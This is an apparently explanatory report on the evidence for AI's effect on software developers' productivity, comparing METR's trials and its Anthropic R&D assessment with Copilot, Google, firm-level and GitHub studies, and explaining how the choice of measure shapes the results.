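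About 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and many of the other respondents came from its staff's professional networks, so the respondents may not be typical. The survey can show what frequent AI users believe, including how their beliefs about speed differ from their beliefs about value, but not whether those beliefs are right.

### Comparing two models on a fixed task

If everyone does the same task, nobody can withhold it or replace it with one that is easier for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), an informal research note by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

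People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

No group in the pilot worked without AI, so it measures the benefit of one model over another but doesn't show how either model changes people's speed compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 left people at 0.84 times their normal speed, as the early-2025 tools did, Fable 5 would bring them to about 1.5 times their normal speed. If Opus 4.6 already doubled their speed, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as normal.

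The task also favours AI, because a program can measure how fast a script runs, so an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that work. A maintainer reviewing a change to a large project often has no such measure. Still, the pilot is better evidence than benchmark scores alone that the newer model helps people more, because people did the work and METR assigned the models at random.

### Research progress at Anthropic

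METR's largest study of AI's effect on work covered a whole company, Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

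Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public case depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. With only the released models, a reader could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

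A doubling in the pace of model improvement doesn't mean that each researcher works twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the speedup for researchers would have to be much larger. Models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training, so if AI speeds up only the methods, those must advance perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $C$. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

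$$\text{rate of new methods} \propto L^{1/2} C^{1/2}$$

If $C$ stays the same, making the rate $g$ times faster requires $g^2$ times as much labour, so a rate two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest improvements get used up sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

The result depends heavily on the assumed exponents. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same calculation would give about 2.7 to 4.8 times before the adjustment for harder ideas. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment, also considers the estimate very uncertain.

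The assessment has a more basic limitation as evidence about the gap between benchmarks and developers' time, because its main public measure is an index of benchmark performance. The index shows that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at a faster rate. This could be partly because AI saves researchers a great deal of time, but METR didn't publish a measurement of the time saved.

### Did the gap close?

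The slowdown has probably ended for developers like those in the first trial. Chance alone doesn't easily explain how much the returning developers' times changed, and the known selection effects mostly make the trial understate speedups.

But a gap between benchmarks and trials can remain after a slowdown ends, because benchmark scores also rose. In the earlier example of 100 one-hour issues, the early 2025 benchmark figure was 50 hours and the trial figure was 119, a gap of 69 hours. By August 2025, the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.9 percent, which leaves about 25 hours by the same naive arithmetic. The second experiment's combined estimate of −6 percent implies 94 hours, so the gap is still about 69 hours.

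That match is a coincidence, given how uncertain the estimates are. The difference falls to 57 hours with the returning developers' estimate of −18 percent, and to 55 with TFD's generous correction for selection. AI would have had to cut completion times by about 75 percent to remove the difference. The survey's median speedup of 3 times is close to that, since it equals a 67 percent cut, and some transcript estimates are larger. However, those figures come from later tools and from people's own estimates or a model's, and they can include tasks that people took on because AI made them quick.

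The available evidence therefore doesn't show that the gap closed. The gap has become harder to measure because fewer developers will work without AI as they find it more useful. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more developers to work without AI. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to withhold individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and METR would need a larger group to detect the same effect.

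## Studies that found productivity gains

Most earlier experiments, unlike METR's 2025 trial, found that AI helped programmers. In the best-known ones, people finished a task up to 56 percent sooner or submitted 26 percent more work. Those experiments used older AI tools than METR's developers had, so better tools can't explain the better results. They also differed from METR's trial in how well people knew the code and in what the researchers counted as finished work.

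### Three early experiments

The 56 percent figure comes from a 2022 experiment with GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool that suggested code as a programmer typed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelancers to write a toy web server in JavaScript and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. The server only had to read a text request and return the right text response. Everyone started from the same skeleton and could see the 12 tests their code had to pass. Timing ended when the code passed all 12, and faster finishers earned more, from $20 up to $160.

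Among the 35 people in each group who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161. That is a 56 percent reduction, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 21 to 89 percent. The researchers, most of whom worked for Microsoft or GitHub, didn't measure code quality.

This task nearly meets the conditions under which a benchmark score would translate directly into time saved. Code was finished once it passed the tests, detecting failures took no effort, and nobody had worked on the project before. The freelancers underestimated how much Copilot had helped, guessing that it had made them 35 percent more productive, whereas METR's developers overestimated the benefit of their tools.

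Google ran a more realistic experiment in mid-2024, described in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). In it, 96 of the company's engineers received an unfinished change with ten files and 474 lines of code. They had to make it log messages from a fictional product, then update the build and test files. They knew Google's development environment but not this code. Half of them could use AI to autocomplete code, adjust pasted code to fit its new location, and make edits requested in plain English. The task counted as complete when all the tests passed.

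In Google's study, engineers with AI took an average of 96 minutes and the others 114, a 16 percent reduction. The better-known 21 percent figure comes from a regression that adjusts for seniority and daily hours of coding. Its confidence interval runs from 40 percent less time to 3 percent more, so the adjusted result isn't statistically significant, although the result of a simpler, unadjusted test was. Paradis and colleagues also acknowledge that Google was evaluating its own tools, which may have biased the result. Still, their estimate and METR's differ by about 2.6 standard errors, which would be unusual if AI had the same effect in both settings.

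Unlike those two experiments, the ones that Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025) involved developers' normal work, at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. The companies offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers in 2022 and 2023, or offered it to some teams weeks before others. Among developers who used Copilot because of the offer, it raised weekly pull requests by 26 percent, with a confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent.

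The estimated gains were 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 percent at Accenture and 54 percent at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically significant on its own. Microsoft's developers had averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, so their gain came to about one extra pull request a month. Accenture had abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs affected 42 percent of its participants. Including a rough estimate from that experiment lowers the combined gain to 21 percent.

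If developers work the same hours and each pull request involves the same amount of work, completing 26 percent more pull requests means working 1.26 times as fast, so each one takes about 21 percent less time.

| Study | Task | Knowledge of the code | AI tools | Outcome | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Toy web server | None, a new project | Copilot autocomplete | Time until 12 visible tests pass | −56% |
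| Paradis and colleagues | Ten-file change at Google | New to the code, used to the environment | Autocomplete, paste adjustment, requested edits | Time until all tests pass | −21% |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | Probably high for most | Copilot autocomplete | Pull requests per week | −21% (converted) |
| METR's 2025 trial | Developers' own issues | Five years on average | Mostly Cursor, with chat and an agent | Time until mergeable | +19% |

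The company experiments are the hardest to reconcile with the theory that AI helps less when developers know the code well, because most of these developers were presumably working on their own teams' software. But Cui and colleagues found suggestive evidence that recent hires and junior staff gained most, which fits the theory. The 26 percent increase in pull requests may also overstate the increase in work completed.

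### More pull requests from the same work

Suppose a developer resolves four issues in a 40-hour week, with one pull request for each. With AI, the developer again resolves four issues in 40 hours, but submits one issue's tests as a separate pull request, and one fix breaks something and needs a follow-up. The AI also writes longer functions and more comments than the developer would have.

| | Without AI | With AI | Apparent gain |
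|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 400 | 700 | 75% |
| Pull requests | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| Issues resolved | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Hours per issue | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A randomized experiment would show the same false gains, because even when randomization makes the two groups of developers comparable, their pull requests can contain different amounts of work. If AI encourages developers to put more work into each pull request, counting pull requests can instead understate the gains.

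Cui and colleagues argue that a company's norms keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. That is reasonable for autocomplete, because the developer still decides what goes into each one. Even so, the data include a Microsoft developer with 892 pull requests in one week, presumably from a script.

The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers' approval rate rose by about 10 percent among Copilot users, but at Accenture, the success rate of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) fell by 17 percent.

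### What changed when firms adopted agents

Researchers need to follow work past the pull request to find out whether extra code becomes extra software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) does this with data from Jellyfish, whose product tracks the activity of engineering teams. The August version covers 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million events such as commits, reviews and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

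Nobody randomly assigned AI to these firms. Chen and Stratton instead use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which takes advantage of the fact that firms adopted AI at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in June and goes from 100 pull requests a month to 140, while a similar firm that hasn't adopted them goes from 100 to 115. The second firm shows what would probably have happened without agents, so the design attributes 25 of the 40 extra pull requests to them:

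$$\text{effect} = (140 - 100) - (115 - 100) = 25$$

The calculation is right only if both firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing out that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. But a firm about to expand its engineering work could have sped up approval, which would make AI's effect on productivity look larger than it was.

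Coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12 percent, commits by 9 percent and pull requests by 5 percent, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents, which can carry out longer tasks semi-autonomously, raised lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent.

Chen and Stratton measured finished software by counting resolved issues in Jira, a work-tracking tool. An issue counts as resolved once its code is in use. They found only small, statistically insignificant increases after firms adopted either kind of tool, and for agents they could rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Because a real gain would be hidden if issues had become bigger, they also used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

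Firms didn't appear to be getting the same output from fewer people, either. The estimated effect of agents on total employment was close to zero, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent. The estimate for engineers alone is less precise and doesn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8 percent.

Chen and Stratton released a revised version of their paper on November 14, with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarizes its estimates. The August estimates for code review come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper.

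| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant, at most +12% | +14%, borderline significant |
| Time in review | +49% | +56% |
| Comments in review | +35% | +39% |

The newer data are more favourable to agents, perhaps because they include five more months of better tools. But pull requests still rose more than twice as much as resolved issues.

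### Why the extra code got stuck

Chen and Stratton conclude that code review had become the bottleneck. In the August version, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13 percent to about 25 percent. Suppose a firm had 100 pull requests a month before it adopted agents and 123 afterward. Reviewers would send back about 31 instead of 13, so the number accepted without changes would rise from 87 to 92, or only 6 percent. Many of the others would eventually be accepted, but only after revision and another review.

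Pull requests didn't get significantly longer, so reviewers weren't simply reading more code in each one. Most likely, the drafts were worse, which fits the faults maintainers found in patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Reviewers may also have become stricter. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company had started requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after it caused outages. The only senior engineer who could approve changes to the junior engineer's project looked at the work about once a week. Both explanations could be true, and the firm-level averages can't distinguish between them.

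According to Woodruff, pull requests waited 60 percent longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 59 percent longer. Firms responded by moving labour from coding to review. The November version estimates that labour spent on coding fell 23 percent and labour spent on review rose 43 percent. Adding reviewers is difficult because 83 percent of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. About 79 percent of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

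Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents, so reviewers may have been catching the extra mistakes by taking longer. Woodruff had expected overloaded reviewers to approve code without reading it properly, but withdrew that claim after seeing the results. But firms that pay to monitor their engineering may be more careful than most, and bug reports are a poor measure of serious failures.

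The bottleneck explains why firms finished little extra software, but not METR's slowdown, which was present before review. If reviewers also needed longer for the AI-assisted changes in METR's trial, counting their time would have increased the measured slowdown.

### Agents on public projects

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also found that some of the gain from AI was lost between writing code and finishing software. The study combined Microsoft's records of AI use with the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

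For developers who had adopted autocomplete, an agent that works alongside them and an agent that works independently, the combined effects were:

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These developers would appear 17 times more productive with AI if a study counted lines of code, but 30 percent more productive if it counted releases (new versions made available to users).

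Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it, $X$, with human effort, $H$. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, the stage's output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

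If $X$ and $H$ both equal 1, $Y$ is also 1. Doubling the code raises $Y$ to only 1.21. Unlimited code raises it to 1.26, because people still have to review the code and prepare the release.

People often adopt a tool just as they start a burst of work, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring the matched developer to have been active on the same day of the earlier year, but they can't rule out that adopters were about to take on bigger projects. A count of releases also doesn't measure their size, so a 30 percent rise would understate the gain if AI let developers put more into each one. But Demirer and colleagues found little sign of extra value to users in four app marketplaces, where more new apps appeared but their total use in their first three months didn't increase.

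*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares the quality of pull requests by five AI agents and by humans in popular repositories. The agents' code needed no more follow-up work per line than human code. The odds that a project later reverted a change ranged from half the human level for the best agent to 1.31 times the human level for the worst.

This seems to conflict with Barnett's finding that agents' merged pull requests were more likely to need a later fix. Both findings could be right if agents' pull requests are longer, since a longer change has more chances to need at least one fix. Claude Code's median pull request was about eight times as large as the other groups'. People may also give agents easier, better-specified tasks, so neither comparison shows how an agent and a person would do on the same issue.

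### Which differences explain the spread

Differences in what was measured probably explain most of the gap between the largest reported gains and the modest ones. The evidence is strong because the gains shrink from one measure to another even within a single study, where the people, projects and tools are the same. Low take-up can't explain why resolved issues rose less than pull requests at Chen and Stratton's firms, since engineers who ignored the agents would lower both gains similarly.

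METR, Peng and colleagues, and Google all measured time, so the choice of measure can't explain why METR's result differs from the other two. The best candidate explanation is familiarity with the code. Peng's freelancers had no existing code to work with, Google's engineers were new to theirs, and METR's developers had worked on their projects for years. The time savings shrank as familiarity increased, but the three experiments differ in many other ways, so they can't prove that familiarity is the cause.

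The studies also differed in when a task counted as finished. The freelancers and Google's engineers could stop when the tests passed, while METR's developers had to produce changes their projects would merge. This requirement must have reduced the benefit of AI to some extent.

The effect of the type of tool is harder to assess because none of these experiments compared autocomplete with agents on the same tasks. An autocomplete suggestion is usually short and easy to ignore, but a developer may spend several minutes prompting an agent and reading its work before rejecting it. That could make a more capable tool less helpful.

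The more recent studies that measure finished work by developers in their usual jobs have fairly similar results. If staffing and hours stayed the same, Chen and Stratton's latest estimate of 14 percent more resolved issues would mean about 12 percent less time per issue. METR's second experiment has a combined estimate of about 6 percent less time, and its interval includes 12 percent. Both figures probably understate the benefit to people who use agents heavily. Chen and Stratton's average includes engineers who rarely used the agents their firms had bought, and METR's experiment lost many of the developers who were least willing to work without AI.
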